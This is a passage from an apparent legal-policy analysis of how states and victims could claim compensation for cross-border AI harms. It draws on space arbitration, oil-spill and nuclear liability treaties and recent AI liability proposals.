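Frozen assets only partly explain the payments, since Europe holds many times more Russian money than the United States ever held of Iran's. Iran agreed to the security account because the same deal restored its access to its other assets. Iraq paid under an order from the Security Council. Russia has not agreed to any such arrangement, and it can veto any Council resolution. A peace agreement might change that if Russia accepted a claims process in return for some of its money, and the evidence in the register would then be ready to use.

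In the AI example, State A is unlikely to freeze its ally's assets. But an AI company that sells abroad has bank accounts, unpaid invoices and perhaps data centres in its customers' countries. A court there could freeze or seize those without taking the host government's money. Central bank assets also have legal protection that a company's assets do not.

### Arbitration open to private parties

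Space law already has a procedure that produces binding awards. In December 2011 the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague that administers arbitrations, issued optional rules for disputes about outer space. States, international organisations, companies and individuals can all use them. A state that agrees to arbitrate under the rules waives its immunity from the proceedings, but not its immunity from having property seized to enforce the award. Courts in most countries can enforce awards under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on foreign arbitral awards.

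The rules also provide for technical expertise and confidentiality, which an AI case would need too. The court keeps lists of specialist arbitrators and scientific experts. If a party's evidence is secret, the tribunal can appoint a confidentiality adviser, who studies the material and reports on it without disclosing it to the other side. An AI company might show such an adviser records that it would never give a foreign government.

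Arbitration depends on both sides' consent, though. A satellite operator and a launch company can put an arbitration clause in their contract, but a farmer has no contract with the owner of the rocket stage that lands on her barn. She could propose arbitration after the accident, but the launching State could ignore her.

A State can solve this by consenting in advance. More than 2,000 treaties on foreign investment are in force, and most contain a standing offer to arbitrate with any investor from the other country. The investor accepts by filing a claim. Governments made these offers because they wanted foreign capital, and some have withdrawn them after losing expensive cases. An AI host State could make the same offer to people injured by its companies' systems, but it would need a comparable reason, such as access to foreign markets for those companies.

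### Tankers and compulsory insurance

The treaties on oil spills from tankers avoid claims between governments almost entirely. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a victim sues the shipowner in the courts of the country where the pollution happened and does not have to prove fault. Large tankers must carry insurance, and the victim can sue the insurer directly. The other member states must recognise the judgment.

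If losses exceed the owner's liability, an international fund pays more, up to a combined ceiling of somewhat under 300 million dollars per spill. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund through a levy. The fund and its predecessor have dealt with more than 150 spills since 1978 and paid more than 700 million pounds, without depending on a war or frozen assets. But the ceiling can be too low for a bad spill. After the *Hebei Spirit* leaked oil off South Korea in 2007, people filed more than 120,000 claims. The fund's limit covered only about three-quarters of the losses the courts accepted, and the Korean government had to pay the rest.

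Member states must also check the insurance of every large tanker that enters their ports, even if it flies the flag of a country outside the treaty. The countries that a spill could harm can therefore impose the main safeguard without the consent of the ship's home state. Countries that import AI could similarly refuse to let a company sell its models unless it carried insurance that local victims could claim on. A country with a large market could probably insist on this, but State C could do so only as part of a bloc. The rule would also not cover a company that had no customers in the country its system harmed.

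### Five changes, and why a host might refuse them

The first change would let victims claim for themselves, so State A's hospitals and patients could still bring a case if State A stayed silent to protect its alliance. A treaty could copy the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, where large claimants filed in their own names and governments filed for everyone else. It could also let small claimants file if their government had not done so within six months. The host could no longer settle everything quietly with one friendly government, and would face thousands of claimants with no interest in preserving the relationship. It might also have to explain to voters why foreigners could use an international tribunal while its own citizens had to use the local courts. Some claimant governments would object too, because private claims could upset their diplomacy.

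Binding awards are harder to obtain. The 1971 compromise left them to voluntary declarations, which the main launching powers never made. An AI host would fear an unlimited bill, and it would also fear judges examining systems that its military also uses. A ceiling on binding awards could address the fear of an unlimited bill. For example, awards could be binding up to 500 million dollars for each claimant State and only recommendations above that. In the AI example, State B's claim of 450 million and State C's of 30 million would be binding in full, as would the first 500 million of State A's 1.2 billion. The United States wanted a ceiling on liability in the space negotiations, so a host might consider a ceiling a fair exchange for accepting binding awards.

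Money set aside beforehand could matter more to a small claimant than anything else. If State C had an 80 per cent chance of winning its 30 million, raising the chance of payment after a win from 50 to 95 per cent would increase its expected payment from 12 million to 22.8 million. A host could object that the money would sit idle for decades, that the deposit would look like an admission that its industry is dangerous, and that companies would move to a country without the requirement. The oil fund partly avoids the first problem by raising most of its money after a spill, when the amount needed is known, but this works only if the companies can still pay by then.

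An AI treaty copied from the Liability Convention would already start its time limit when a government discovers the damage and its source, but one year is too short if victims are also suing. Three years would be safer, with a pause during lawsuits. A longer period would also help with harm that comes to light gradually, such as an AI coding tool inserting flaws into hospital software for years. Hosts and insurers would dislike keeping old models and records for so long, and some evidence would disappear anyway. In return, they could ask for a final cut-off, which the Liability Convention lacks but nuclear treaties have. Under the Paris Convention, used mainly in western Europe, property claims generally expire after ten years and, since its latest revision, injury claims after thirty.

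The last change would be a system for mass claims like the one for Kuwait, with fixed payments for common losses and individual hearings only for large ones. Without it, a three-member Commission with a one-year deadline could hardly examine the losses of thousands of businesses. The host would complain that it was paying people who had proved very little. The treaty could let it audit a random sample of claims and reduce the total accordingly. If 40 claims in a sample of 400 turned out to be unfounded, the true share in the whole group would very probably lie between 7 and 13 per cent, however many claims there were. An audit would cost less than contesting every claim, and a host that wanted to settle quickly might prefer it.

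### What the AI proposals say about claims between states

Tran comes closest to discussing compensation across borders, and compares schemes for vaccine injuries, financial crises and nuclear accidents. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes paid for vaccine injuries without proof of fault, even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. The programmes also reduced manufacturers' risk of lawsuits worldwide, and AI companies might support a fund for the same reason. But Tran doubts that governments should pay for AI accidents as they did for vaccine injuries, because private companies drive the technology and its benefits to the public are less clear. Public money could cover the companies' losses while they kept the profits.

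In the nuclear model in Tran's comparison, the reactor operator is liable without fault, and victims bring all their claims against it. The Paris Convention and its supplement divide the cost into layers. The operator's insurance covers at least 700 million euros, the operator's country at least another 500 million, and the member states together at least 300 million more. These minimums total 1.5 billion euros, or about 1.7 billion dollars. In the AI example, that would roughly cover the most the three governments could claim under the copied treaty, 1.68 billion dollars, but only about a third of the 4.94 billion dollars their countries lost.

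That last rule, which lawyers call channelling, would be difficult to copy. A nuclear plant has one operator with substantial assets, whereas an AI system may combine one company's model with another's software and run in a hospital that changed the settings. If the treaty made the company closest to the victim liable, that company might be a start-up in a poor country that could never pay. Tran thinks that finding the right company to hold liable may be infeasible in practice. Making the model's developer liable would at least place the claim on a firm with money, though that firm might then pay for others' mistakes.

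Fixed insurance minimums could also shut out countries with little capital or weak insurance markets. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and thinks rivalry between the United States and China would make an agreement hard to negotiate. Tran concludes that AI will probably need some combination of strict liability, pooled funds and risk sharing between states, but deliberately proposes no particular institution. The paper therefore does not specify who would file a claim, who would decide it or whether the decision would be binding.

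In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if an AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading AI companies would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, based on a formula that uses factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from the American associations of insurers that pay policyholders when a member goes bankrupt. Because each company might have to pay for its rivals' mistakes, Friedman expects them to watch each other and share safety tools.

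Companies might also take more risks if they knew others would help pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to have others pay only after the responsible company has used up its own resources. But bankrupting a company could interrupt important safety work or let a more reckless competitor buy its assets, so Friedman also considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum.

Such a pool would make the host State's courts far more useful to foreign victims, who could still be paid if the liable company went bankrupt. But the plan relies on ordinary liability law to decide who owes what, and Friedman concedes that it would have little effect if courts rarely found AI companies liable. The plan also has no procedure for claims between States. An American statute could not easily make Chinese companies contribute, or a Chinese statute American ones, so each host State might need its own pool. A country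 with only one leading AI company would have no other leading companies to include in its pool.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, would supply some of the missing liability law. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the ground that their work is ultra-hazardous. Dembling made a similar argument for absolute liability in space. But the bill is written for American state legislatures, which cannot commit the United States to pay another government or appear before an international commission.

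*Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) proposes a treaty system with international bodies to classify dangerous models and the chips used to train them. Its accountability section covers reporting, monitoring, complaints and enforcement. Enforcement here means sanctions against a state that fails to control its companies, not compensation for the states those companies have harmed. A finding that a government had failed in this way could still help an injured state prove a breach of due diligence.

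None of these four proposals is modelled on the Liability Convention. Llerena's table of existing accountability systems draws on treaties about drugs, nuclear material, biological weapons and endangered species, among others, but not the Convention. Some space lawyers have connected AI with the Convention, but they ask who should pay when an AI-controlled satellite causes an accident. An AI treaty could combine strict liability for developers with an industry pool, and let injured people claim on the pool directly. Its drafters would still have to decide what happens when the pool runs out and one government has to ask another for the rest.
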